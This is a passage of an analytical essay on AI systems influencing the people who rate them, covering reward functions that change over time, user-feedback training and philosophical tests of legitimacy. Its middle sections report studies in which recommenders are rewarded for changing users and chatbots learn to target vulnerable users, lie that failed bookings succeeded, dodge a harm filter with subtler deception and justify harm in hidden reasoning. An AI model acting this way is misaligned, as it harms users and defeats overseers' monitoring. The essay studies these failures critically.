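A constructed example with one user and one model shows why new measurements can't correct the error. If each gives the other's belief a weight of 1.2, the first round's measurements keep a sixth of the total weight in their average belief forever. If they counted every measurement once, that share would fall to 0.1 per cent after 1,000 rounds. In Hardt's model, the signal enters every round with the same strength, but here the recycled evidence grows faster than the new evidence, so the errors of the first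 few rounds determine the result.

Empirical support for this mechanism is limited. Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a language model and had them repeatedly consult an adviser who summarised their views. The simulated people became more alike in their opinions and more confident in them. In real conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models, the researchers also found lasting drops in the diversity of users' messages after new versions were released, but diversity sometimes rose over time. Changes in who uses a new version, or for what, could also affect diversity, and less diverse messages don't show that anyone's beliefs are false.

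### Signals that contain a prejudice

A stable signal does not depend on the deployed model, but it may still be unfair or wrong. Suppose the medicines reviewer is stricter when a question contains spelling mistakes, which adds 0.1 to her score for an otherwise identical reply. If she does this whichever model is deployed, the 0.1 is part of her stable signal. With β = 0.5, retraining doubles the difference to 0.2.

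The tests for reaction to the learner would not flag this prejudice, because it remains when engineers change the first model and may remain when they recruit new judges, if the new judges share it. Nor do the tests settle whether independence from the learner gives a standard any authority. To find this prejudice, engineers could show the judge the same reply to two versions of a question that differ only in spelling. They would also need a reason to count a difference in her judgments as an error, and the sequence of retrained models does not provide one.

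## Which version of the judge should count

A system that acts on a judge's behalf has to decide which of her standards is better, while a system that only predicts her labels can follow her from one standard to the next. Suppose Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. If she later tells it to forget that and order her fast food, the assistant has to go against one of her two instructions.

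The assistant may also have influenced the second instruction. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They imagine that developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's later satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health then serves that goal better than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up content with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

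### A decision process with several versions of one person

The usual model of step-by-step decisions is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states of the world, the system's possible actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a *reward function* that scores each action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

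M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S is the set of states of the outside world, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of possible versions of the person. A version θ includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she evaluates an action. The rule T gives the probabilities of the next state and the next version, given the current ones and the action, so the system's actions can change the person. Each version has its own reward function R_θ.

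Each version of the person can score any action, including actions taken when the person is a different version. For example, Alice can say today how the assistant should treat a request she will make next year. A policy is optimal for version θ if it has the highest expected total score when R_θ scores every step. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal for every version that could occur.

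### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state or leaves him there. The two versions of Bob score the actions as follows.

| Action | Natural Bob | Influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

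Natural Bob never wants to see the theories, even when he would believe them, while Influenced Bob always wants to see them. No policy is best for both, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time score each step by the user's preferences at that moment. The sum of these scores is the *real-time reward*. If the system shows Bob the theories, he objects at the first step (−100) and approves at each later step (+100). Over two steps, showing him the theories gives 0 and doing nothing gives 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. The system therefore does best by turning Bob into a believer whenever its *horizon*, the number of steps it counts, is longer than two.

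Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a finite process without chance events, in which the person can change from a first version to a second but not back. If the average score per step can be higher after the change than without it, influencing the person becomes optimal over a long enough horizon, because the initial loss in score is fixed while the gain grows with every step.

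We can conclude from the scores that Bob is better off as a believer only if both versions of him score on a common scale, which is hard to establish. Natural Bob could also object more strongly by giving the first conspiracy theory −1,000, and then influencing him would not produce a higher total score until the horizon reached 13 steps. But influenced Bob could raise his scores in response, and nothing in the model would stop the two versions from continuing to adjust them.

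A system that maximizes the sum of real-time scores can even act against the preferences of every version of a person. In another example from the same work, the first version gives inaction 5 and influence 0, and the second gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Both versions therefore prefer inaction at every step. Three steps of inaction total 15, but influencing the person twice and then doing nothing totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system changes the person only because the second version gives higher scores to both actions.

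### Shorter horizons and repeated retraining

A system that looked only one step ahead would leave natural Bob alone, but it could still influence people in ways that bring immediate reward. In another example, clickbait raises a user's engagement at once but makes him distrust later recommendations. A one-step system chooses clickbait. A system with a longer horizon can avoid it, but may find other ways to increase its reward, such as making the user addicted.

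Retraining can also make a short-sighted system optimize over a longer horizon than its designers intended. Suppose a company trains a recommender to predict how long a viewing session will last after each video, and always shows the video with the longest prediction. The recommender does not plan a sequence of videos, but engineers retrain it on recent sessions, whose length depends partly on what it recommended later in the session. Carroll and colleagues show that each round of retraining then works like a step of policy improvement, a standard method in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the policy that is best over the whole session. This result holds less exactly for real recommenders, because users change for outside reasons and the predictions contain errors.

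### Locking in the first version

The system could instead score every step by Bob's initial values. If he starts in his natural state, three steps of conspiracy theories score −300 and three steps of inaction score 30, so the system leaves him alone. If he starts as a believer, the theories score 300 and inaction scores −300, so the system keeps showing him the theories. If a chance event returned him to his natural state, the system would ignore his objections and make him a believer again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob for his values again at regular intervals may not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

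They describe a similar risk for a therapy chatbot. Its developers learn what a user named Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then train the chatbot to satisfy those wishes over long conversations. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own.

Scoring by initial values can also give the system an incentive to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. An assistant that scores by this ambition encourages him to become one and keeps encouraging him afterwards. Derek the poet dislikes his life and gives it −10 at every step, but his later scores do not count.

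### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system that can influence the person it serves. In the table, "inaction" means what would happen without the system's influence.

| Objective | Whose values score the action | Influence it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The version present at each step | Moving the person to a version that gives higher scores | Makes Bob a believer at any horizon above two steps |
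| Final reward | The last version scores every step | Producing a last version that approves of what happened | Makes Bob a believer even if only one step counts |
| Initial reward | The first version scores every step | Whatever the first version wants, including keeping the person as he is | Locks in bad values and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | The versions expected at each step under inaction | Whatever those versions want, even if it changes the person | Makes Derek a poet and gives up on improving his natural development |
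| Constrained real-time reward | The version present, but the system may not alter how the versions develop | None | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The version present scores only the next action | Influence that pays off at once | Chooses clickbait and cannot plan useful help |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | Whatever that version wants | The designers may choose the wrong version |
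| ParetoUD | Every version compares the policy with inaction | Only influence that no version considers worse than inaction | Often allows only inaction |

The final reward protects Bob even less than the real-time reward does, because it never counts his first objection. After one step of conspiracy theories, the last version of Bob is influenced Bob, who gives that step 100. After one step of inaction, the last version is natural Bob, who gives that step 10.

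Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots on people's ratings, can resemble this objective. Annotators compare replies after reading them, so a model can raise a reply's score by flattering them or hiding information. If each complete reply counts as one step, the method looks more like the myopic objective. The comparison with existing methods therefore depends on modelling choices. Carroll and colleagues see performative prediction as mostly about this one-step optimisation, even when the model influences people for longer.

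ParetoUD is named for two conditions. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every version expects at least as high a total from it as from inaction. Among these policies, the system picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other would be better for some version and at least as good for the rest. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, and every version of Taylor considers staying stuck the worst outcome. The system may encourage either career, although Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher disagree about which is better. In Bob's case, natural Bob would veto every policy except inaction.

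None of the eight objectives gives a good result in every example. Some reward influence that seems wrong, and others rule out help that the person might later value. The examples show that each objective can fail, but they are small and their scores are invented, so they give little evidence of how often it would.

### When the same numbers describe manipulation and coaching

Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a better formula would solve the problem. In another example, Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she scores inaction 10 and a nudge −100. When energetic, she scores inaction −100 and a nudge 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't like it.

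Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, the same possible actions and the same changes between versions. Yet many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but forbid the system to convert Bob. If both intuitions are right, no formula based only on the mathematical structure can give the right answer in both cases, because its input is the same in each.

The same problem arose with the medicines reviewer. Her agreement with the filter could mean that she had learned something or that she had lost her sense of an ordinary answer, and we could not tell which even if we also knew her earlier scores. *Constructive Alignment* makes a related point about expressed preferences. A system can satisfy them by respecting people's agency or by shaping what they come to want, and we cannot tell which it did just from the fact that the preferences are satisfied.

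One objection is that the model leaves out relevant facts that designers could record, such as whether the system deceived anyone or whether Diana had asked for nudges in advance. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on this incompleteness, but they expect it to be very hard to include everything relevant in practice. Their argument rules out any formula that uses only the scores and transitions, but it doesn't rule out one that uses a richer description.

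Designers still have to make this choice if they rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process. They can do so by including the history of actions and versions in the state, and one reward function is then enough. But to write that function, they must first decide how to score a whole history, which includes deciding how much each version counts.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* counts it as an alignment failure when a system earns rewards for acting against a user's true preferences. Applying this criterion requires a way to identify those preferences. Carroll and colleagues question whether each person has a single true reward function, and think designers could not access it even if it existed. People's feedback also reflects passing moods, biases and mistaken beliefs, and current methods cannot reliably separate these from what a person values.

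### Language models trained on user ratings

The examples so far assume that a system would find the kinds of influence that increase its reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models do this in practice. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round the model talked to simulated users, another language model produced the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers retrained the first model on those ratings.

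The conversations covered four situations. Some users wanted a therapy chatbot to support a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and rated it highly if it did. Others asked for help with a booking that failed because of an error they could not see. A third group was unsure whether to try something harmful, and a fourth asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful urges and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. It left the dangers out of its advice and agreed with political views, however extreme. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

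All the users in these runs rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers ran the therapy conversations again with a mixed population, in which as few as 2 per cent of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful urge. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them. Encouraging everyone would have brought bad ratings from the other 98 per cent, so the chatbot had to treat the two groups differently to get the highest total rating.

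Standard tests did not detect the harm because it was narrowly targeted. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot's scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks were the same as before the training. In the therapy conversations, adding safety data to the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three quarters of the training set.

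The researchers also used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before each retraining. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot switched from falsely claiming success to deceptively talking users out of the booking, for example by questioning whether the weather was good enough for the trip. The filter model was less reliable at identifying this as harmful.

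When the researchers let a trained chatbot reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. A reviewer who reads that reasoning could therefore find a reassuring explanation for a harmful reply. The reasoning doesn't establish what caused the reply, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

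Williams and colleagues expect annotators to be harder to exploit individually than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply. The exception is when annotators talk to the model themselves, as they did in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because the conversation can contain clues about them.

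### Exploiting a weakness or changing a standard

These experiments show that training on ratings can teach a model to exploit a judge's weaknesses, but not that it changes her standard. The user with the failed booking approves because she thinks she has a ticket. If she learned that the booking had failed, she would presumably withdraw her approval by the same standard. The vulnerable therapy users reward encouragement both before and after the chatbot's training because the researchers instructed the simulator to rate that way.

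The conversations about trying something harmful come closest to a change in the judge. If the chatbot's advice leads a user to try it, the simulation gives her a good experience, and she may then rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. But the researchers wrote this reaction into the simulation and call the set-up unrealistic. The effect also lasts only for a two-turn conversation, and no simulated user carries a new standard into the next round of training.

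In the 2026 image-generator experiments by Wei and colleagues, the simulated users' taste did change across rounds, but it followed a formula. Jakesch and colleagues found that real people's opinions changed after they wrote with a slanted assistant, but the researchers had chosen the slant and the model did not learn it from the writers' ratings. Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual questions and code. Those evaluators, too, made mistakes, which does not mean that they adopted a new standard.

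To show that training on ratings changes a standard, researchers could use the comparison described earlier, between judges of a retrained model and judges of an unchanging one. Before retesting the judges, they would also have to correct any false beliefs the model had given them. If the two groups' judgments still differed, deception alone could not explain the difference.

Carroll and colleagues' decision process does not make this distinction by itself. Since a version of a person includes her beliefs, a lie about a booking and a change in her values can both count as influence. They find it strange to treat a change of belief as a change in someone's reward function, and suggest that designers could score actions by what a person would say if her beliefs were correct. This would remove the reward for lying about the booking. It might also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, if Bob approves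 of the theories only because he falsely believes them. It would not help with Derek, because he already knows how unhappy poetry will make him.

### Penalising departures from the natural course

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to limit a recommender's influence on users' preferences without deciding which values are best. Designers choose some preference changes that they trust, called *safe shifts*, and penalise the recommender for moving users far from them. One option is to treat only unchanged preferences as safe. Preferences also change without a recommender, so a less restrictive option is the *natural preference shift*, which is how a user's preferences would have developed on their own.

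The method first predicts how a new recommender would change users before anyone deploys it. A neural network learns from past lists of items and users' choices how preferences develop, given an assumed rule for how people choose. The designers then simulate the new recommender with these predicted users. If xₜ is the item that a user chooses at step t, uₜ her preferences under the recommender and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ her preferences under a safe shift, the distance is

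D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ].

The product xₜ · uₜ is the item's value to the user. The distance is therefore large if she values what she chose much more than she would have without the recommender's influence.

In a constructed example, a chatbot gives a user only blunt replies for three rounds. Her taste for them is 0.6 in the first round, 0.7 in the second and 0.8 in the third, but it would have stayed at 0.5 without the chatbot. The total value of the replies is 2.1 by her actual taste and 1.5 by the taste she would have had, so D, the difference, is 0.6.

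The measure misses some changes in preference because it counts only items that the user chose. Suppose her taste for blunt replies stays at 0.5, but her taste for mild ones falls from 0.5 to 0 while she sees only blunt ones. D is then zero, although she has lost half of her preferences. The researchers note that designers could use another measure of distance.

In their simulation, a recommender that maximised long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards one point, and a short-sighted recommender did so less strongly. The natural preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. By the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender was 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40 per cent worse than a recommender with the penalty. Because the researchers had optimised the penalised recommender to stay close to the safe shifts, its better score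 mainly shows that the optimisation worked, and doesn't establish whether real users would be better off.

Defining the natural course is also difficult. Carroll and colleagues approximate it with a recommender that picks items at random, but random items influence people too. Researchers studying how social media platforms amplify content have used other baselines, including a chronological feed, a different recommender and no platform at all. In the 2024 clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

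A company has the same problem with the medicines reviewer. Her cutoff was 7 when she read unfiltered drafts and approached 4 as the engineers retrained the filter. If unfiltered drafts are the baseline, a penalty would pull the filter back towards 7. But the company's own model wrote those drafts, and a blunter or milder model would have given her a different starting cutoff. If the baseline is instead a reviewer who never reads chatbot replies, engineers would have to recruit one and ask her to judge as few replies as possible.

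Even a well-defined natural course may be a bad one. Suppose Bob's friends would have made him a believer without the system's help. The natural-shifts objective would then come to score the system's actions by a believer's values. A penalty for moving Bob off his natural course would apply whether or not that course is good, and would discourage the system from giving him evidence that changed his mind.

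## Whether convergence makes the learned standard legitimate

A person's natural course can be a bad one, so comparing a judge with it doesn't settle whether a change in her standard was acceptable. A company might look instead at where she ended up. Once retraining has settled, the medicines reviewer agrees with the filter, and nobody made her agree. The company could argue from this that the filter's standard is legitimate:

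1. In the limit of retraining, the judge and the learner agree.
2. Nobody forced the judge to agree.
3. Unforced agreement is endorsement.
4. A standard that the judge endorses has authority over the learner.

If all four premises are true, the standard has authority over the learner. But each premise is doubtful for at least one of the judges described so far.

### Agreement, force and endorsement

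Some judges never come to agree with a stable learner and may reject many of its decisions, even though no other model would do better on their labels. A stable mixture of models exists even for the contrarian judge, who always contradicts the current prediction.

Other judges do agree without being threatened. The echoing judge, for example, copies the model's predictions. But an influence can undermine a judgment without any threat. Christman (1991) points out in *Autonomy and Personal History* that hypnosis and subliminal messages change what people want without stopping them from acting on it. If "force" covers only threats, the echoing judge's agreement is unforced, but it hardly looks like endorsement. If it also covers influences like hypnosis, the company needs to know how the judge came to agree before it can claim that nobody forced her.

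Endorsing a rule normally involves knowing the rule and having some alternative in mind, but a judge can label drafts without either. The judge who forbids the worst tenth of each batch is never asked whether the chatbot should stop answering altogether, although retraining on her labels leads to that. In the two-orders example, the judge agrees with a threshold of 0.333 after one search and 0.467 after the other, but she never compares the two.

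Even a judge who reads the rule and approves it may lack the standing to impose it. A reviewer who is stricter when a question contains spelling mistakes might openly defend this as a sensible precaution. But the users who get worse answers have not agreed to the rule, and her approval does not resolve their complaint.

### A guarantee that covers every judge

Farina and Perdomo's theorem about stable mixtures makes no assumption about how the judge responds. This is useful to a company that doesn't know how its reviewers react, but it also means that stability provides no information about them. Let H be the hypothesis that the final standard is the judge's own, and let C be the observation that the learner's models form a stable mixture. By Bayes' rule,

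odds of H after seeing C = odds of H before × P(C | H) / P(C | not H).

If a low-regret learner produces C with every possible judge, including an echo, then C has probability 1 under either hypothesis, and observing it doesn't change the odds. A company that was 50 per cent confident before retraining should still be 50 per cent confident afterwards.

A check that could have failed is more informative. In a hypothetical example, the company shows the final filter to new judges, who accept it 90 per cent of the time if it matches the original judge's own standard and 30 per cent of the time if it does not. If they accept it, the company's confidence that the filter matches that standard should rise from 50 to 75 per cent.

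The conclusion applies only to what the theorem guarantees. Other observations from the same process can be evidence about the judge. For example, plain retraining with a pure echo never leaves the starting model, so if the filter's cutoff moves from 10 to 4, the judge isn't a pure echo. Her standard could still have moved along with the filter. Stability isn't evidence against the final standard being hers, either. It may well be hers, but the company has to show this in some other way.

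### If there was no standard to displace

The reasoning so far assumes that the judge had a standard of her own, but she may not have had one. Before the chatbot existed, the reviewer may never have considered how precisely a machine should answer a stranger's question about sedatives. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight uses the moral questions raised by generative AI as an example of an area where a person may have no prior judgments and can form new ones.

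*Constructivists* hold that at least some correct standards result from a process of choice or reasoning and don't exist before it. A constructivist could say that retraining didn't displace an existing correct standard, just as Wheeler's questions didn't replace a word that the other players had already chosen. Somebody had to decide how the chatbot should answer. If the process was sound, its result may be right because the process produced it, and no independent fact could make it wrong.

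Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, gives the best-known support for this reply. He derives principles of justice from the choice people would make in an *original position*, an imagined situation in which nobody knows their own place in society. On this view, the chosen principles determine the moral facts, and the people who choose them also decide how simple or complex those facts should be.

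Rawls also explains when a procedure can make its own result right. If several people want equal slices of a cake, one of them can cut it and take the last piece. Equal division is the right result whatever procedure they use, and this procedure ensures it. Rawls calls this *perfect procedural justice*. A criminal trial is an example of *imperfect procedural justice*. It should convict the defendant only if he is guilty, but even a properly conducted trial can get this wrong. *Pure procedural justice* applies where there is no independent test of the result. After a series of fair bets, for example, any distribution of the players' money is fair.

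If standards for chatbots resemble the result of fair bets, a company needs to show that the procedure was fair, not that the final threshold matches an earlier one. Rawls's conditions for the bets are that each has an expected gain of zero, that people enter them voluntarily under fair conditions, and that nobody cheats. Reaching an end point doesn't show that a process was fair, because a rigged game also ends with some distribution of money.

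The judge who forbids the worst tenth of what she sees fails the condition of zero expected gain, because her filter becomes stricter every round, whatever the drafts contain. The reviewer who follows her own precedents meets the condition. Her expected rate of forbidding after the next decision equals her current rate, so her process resembles a series of fair bets. Even so, she may end up allowing almost every borderline draft, including some that would harm people. Rawls himself says that a fair social system makes its outcome just only "within a certain range".

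Many reviewers probably have a partly formed standard. For example, a hypothetical reviewer might always have forbidden drafts above 0.7 and allowed those below 0.2, but had no view on the rest. A fair procedure could set the threshold anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7 without overriding her. Both results of the two-orders example meet this condition, but a filter that blocks everything would override her on drafts below 0.2.

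Rawls requires that people actually carry out the procedure. Otherwise one could call almost any distribution of money fair, since some series of fair bets might have produced it. To defend a threshold of 0.467, a company therefore needs a record of the questions it asked, because it isn't enough that a neutral order of questions might have led there.

The constructivist reply also works better for some parts of a standard than for others. The people involved may be free to decide how blunt an answer should sound. But whether a dose is dangerous doesn't depend on any procedure, so a threshold for sedatives is partly like a trial verdict, which can be wrong even if everyone followed the rules.

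### Reflective equilibrium

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that people justify rules of reasoning and particular inferences by adjusting each to the other until they agree. Rawls applied a similar method to ethics and called its end point *reflective equilibrium*. A person begins with her *considered judgments*, leaving out any she made hesitantly, while upset, or with something to gain. She compares them with general principles and revises both until they match.

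This method gives the company a better argument than unforced agreement does, because Rawls expects the judge to react. Someone presented with an appealing account of her sense of justice may revise her judgments to fit it. For Rawls, the best account is the one that matches her judgments after this reflection, even if another account fit them better before. A reviewer who changes her labels after seeing what the filter does may be reflecting in the same way.

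Ordinary retraining leaves out much of what Rawls had in mind. He distinguishes a narrow version, in which a person considers only principles that already come close to her judgments, from a wide one, in which she considers every plausible alternative and the arguments for it. He says only the wide version is of interest to moral philosophy, although nobody can carry it out completely. Retraining is close to the narrow version, because the reviewer usually sees the results of one filter at a time, and each filter fits her latest labels. Some of her labels may not count as considered judgments if she was tired or the company paid her for agreeing with the model.

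The two kinds of stability also differ in what can disturb them. *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, a comment on an online forum, notes that philosophers usually use the term for a temporary coherence that new considerations can disturb, while many forum members use it for a final state, such as the one a person would reach after considering all possible moral arguments. A performatively stable filter stays the same when trained on more labels of the kind that produced it, but it may change if the reviewer hears a new argument.

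Path dependence remains a problem even for careful reflection. Rawls says that a person's initial judgments or the course of their reflection may affect which equilibrium they reach, and he sets the matter aside as beyond our reach. Knight reports two replies from defenders of the method. T. M. Scanlon suggests tracing two conflicting equilibria back to where they diverged and checking whether either person made a worse decision there. If both paths look equally good, both results may be justified. The second reply is that a person who knows the psychological research on bias from the order of cases can try to correct for it.

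In the two-orders example, the thresholds differ only because of which question came first, and that is no reason to prefer either one. Correcting for order may also be hard. Levari's participants kept widening their category of blue even after a warning that blue dots would become rarer. Knight also cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in which neither reflection nor expertise reduced order effects among professional philosophers.

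Kelly and McGrath (2010), in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?*, object that someone can follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly from an unreasonable starting point. Suppose a calm person with nothing to gain feels certain that morality requires occasionally killing people at random. His conviction counts as a considered judgment, and he may find principles that fit it. His views are then in equilibrium but no more reasonable than before.

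Knight replies that a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism might also follow scientific procedure and reach unreasonable conclusions. Excluding bad judgments in advance would require moral and epistemic criteria that are open to dispute, so in this method judgments are filtered only during reflection, when all the relevant theories are available. Scanlon accepts that a person who has searched conscientiously for equilibrium may still not be justified in accepting the result.

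The reply defends the method by claiming less for it, so it doesn't help the company. If even a conscientious search through rival principles can leave someone with an unjustified standard, a match between labels and predictions can do so more easily. To meet this kind of worry, Baumberger and Brun require not only coherence but also that enough of the resulting commitments have some credibility that doesn't come from fitting the rest. An echoing judge provides no such credibility. A judge with a stable signal provides something independent of the learner, but that doesn't make the signal credible, since it may contain a prejudice.

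### Starting again from other models and orders

Engineers can look for better evidence by rerunning the process from a different starting model or with the questions in a different order. If the results differ, an arbitrary choice of starting model or question order helped determine at least one of them. This check detects the echoing judge and the two-orders judge.

The judge who forbids the worst tenth passes, because retraining from any starting point ends with a filter that blocks everything. A judge who is always prejudiced against spelling mistakes can also pass. Engineers can make an echo pass by adding to the loss a penalty that brings the scores to zero from any starting point.

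Two runs can match while the standard keeps changing, because in Hardt's model the starting point can stop mattering even if the judge never settles. If her reactions repeat in a cycle, every run ends up following the same cycle. In a constructed example, each of the judge's scores is half the previous prediction plus her own contribution, which alternates between 0 and 0.3. Two runs that start at scores of 0 and 1 differ by less than 0.001 after ten rounds, but both keep alternating between about 0.2 and 0.4.

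A defender of the check can reply that it was only meant to detect accidents of history, and that other checks can deal with prejudice and moving targets. The check can also be too strict. If the reviewer in the two-orders example understood both thresholds and was content with either, the choice between them might matter no more than which side of the road a country drives on. The company would still need to pick one threshold and apply it to everyone, so that similar users get similar answers.

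### Asking the judge before and after

The company could ask the judge for her standard before the first query and later check whether the judge as she was then would have accepted the result. This would protect the two-orders judge, who would have allowed a draft at 0.3 and might object to a filter at 0.467 because it lets through drafts she used to forbid.

But the earlier judge may have known less. Suppose the reviewer first allows a reply that combines moderate doses of two medicines, then learns that the combination can stop a person's breathing and forbids it. Her earlier self would reject the stricter rule because she didn't know of the danger. A better check would ask the earlier judge about the process that changes her standard instead of the result. She could agree in advance to change her standard when she learns of a new danger, but not when seeing mild replies has only made ordinary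 ones look extreme. This depends on how well she can foresee what will influence her, and asking her is itself a query that may influence her.

The later judge knows more and has to work with the rule, but her approval is too easy to obtain. An echoing judge approves of anything, and the assistant won Alice's approval by soothing her worries.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines a related change in preferences. The fox in the fable can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* when it adjusts to what is available through a process the person doesn't control or notice. He contrasts this with learning and deliberately shaping one's character. A reviewer who reads only what passes the filter may come to dislike frank answers for much the same reason the fox dislikes the grapes.

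An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing options return, whereas something learned tends to stay. Engineers could test for this by letting the reviewer read unfiltered drafts again for a few weeks. The slow reviewer described earlier, whose cutoff closes half the remaining distance each week, would move from 4 to 5.5, then 6.25, then 6.625, on the way back to 7. That would suggest that the filter had kept her strict, but if she stayed at 4, she might have learned something.

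Whether a change lasts after the influence stops doesn't reliably show whether the influence was legitimate, since the effects of a damaging influence can last and those of a welcome one can fade. Diana's energy and Bob's belief in conspiracy theories both disappear when the influence stops, so a test of reversal can't distinguish coaching Diana from manipulating Bob.

According to the philosopher Bernard Williams's *critical theory principle* for political power, people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power it is supposed to justify produced that acceptance. Suppose a government controls all the newspapers and cites its popularity as proof that it should control them. Even if the popularity is real, it doesn't independently support the government.

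A company is in a similar position when its filter decides what the reviewer reads and it then relies on her agreement. The comparison isn't exact, since a company does not coerce its reviewer as a government can. It fits better where users have no other source of answers and the company cites their satisfaction as a reason to keep blocking some answers.

One objection is that every education produces acceptance. Students believe a theorem because a school taught it to them, and the school's authority rests partly on such beliefs. Williams answered by asking whether people would still accept the justification if they understood how they had come to accept it. Students can still check the proof after learning how schools teach mathematics, but readers who learn that the government chose every article they read have less reason to trust their good opinion of the government.

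### Reasons that the judge could assess

The theorem example suggests looking at why the judge changed her cutoff. If she lowered it because engineers showed her reports of poisonings, she could examine the reports and reject them if they were false, but she had nothing to examine if she lowered it because the filter had removed all the frank replies. This distinction fits Rawls's account of reflection, in which people are especially likely to revise a judgment when they find an explanation that undermines their confidence in it.

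True and relevant reasons can still mislead. In a constructed example, a company has 40 reports on users who received detailed answers. In 20 the user came to harm, and in the other 20 the user avoided a dangerous mistake. The company shows the reviewer only the reports of harm. She can check every report she is shown, but her new cutoff is still based on half of the evidence. The test could also count the evidence the company withheld, which would bring it closer to wide reflective equilibrium. But the reviewer couldn't apply that test alone, because she doesn't know what the company withheld.

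A test of reasons can also reject good changes. An experienced nurse may recognise a dangerous request without being able to say how. If engineers insist on a reason, she may come up with one afterwards. The order of the cases may have shaped that reason too, as it shaped the principles philosophers endorsed in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 experiment.

### A history that the judge would not reject

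Christman's theory of autonomy concerns the whole process by which a person acquired a desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Second, her lack of resistance is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

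Christman argues that coherence can't replace these conditions. On some theories, a person is autonomous if her desires, values and principles form an integrated whole. He objects that someone can manipulate a person until they fit together. Extending the requirement to her whole life doesn't help, because "an entire life can be 'coherently' manipulated". The same objection applies to the argument from convergence, because agreement among the judge's labels, her present threshold and the filter is a kind of coherence, and the learner may have produced all of it.

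To apply Christman's conditions to the judge in the two-orders example, engineers would tell her that similar judges ended with thresholds near 0.333 or 0.467, depending on the first question. If she says she would have resisted this influence had she noticed it, her threshold fails the test. She can say so even if 0.467 still seems right to her, because she objects to how she came to hold it. A reviewer who changed her mind after reading sound reports of poisonings would probably not object in this way.

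She might also resent a harsh training course and still be glad of what it taught her. Christman later described the condition in terms of *non-alienation*, which Quante (2012) examines in *Assessing “non-alienation” in John Christman’s conception of personal autonomy*. Roughly, a person who reflects on how she came to have a desire should not want to disown the desire. On this version, some resentment of the course need not make the resulting standard any less her own.

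The hardest case is an influence so strong that it persists even after the person learns of it. Christman raises this case against a similar theory by Robert Young, in which a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning where it came from. Strong enough conditioning could make her identify with it anyway. A similar problem arises if an echoing judge also copies the model's predictions about her own history, because she then approves of how she came to her standard whenever the model predicts that she will.

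Christman replies by ruling out acceptance that depends on factors that inhibit self-reflection. This handles the conditioned person, but someone must then decide which factors inhibit self-reflection, and asking her won't settle it. Mele also objects that the rationality condition covers only her reflection on how the desire developed. Christman told him in correspondence that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present.

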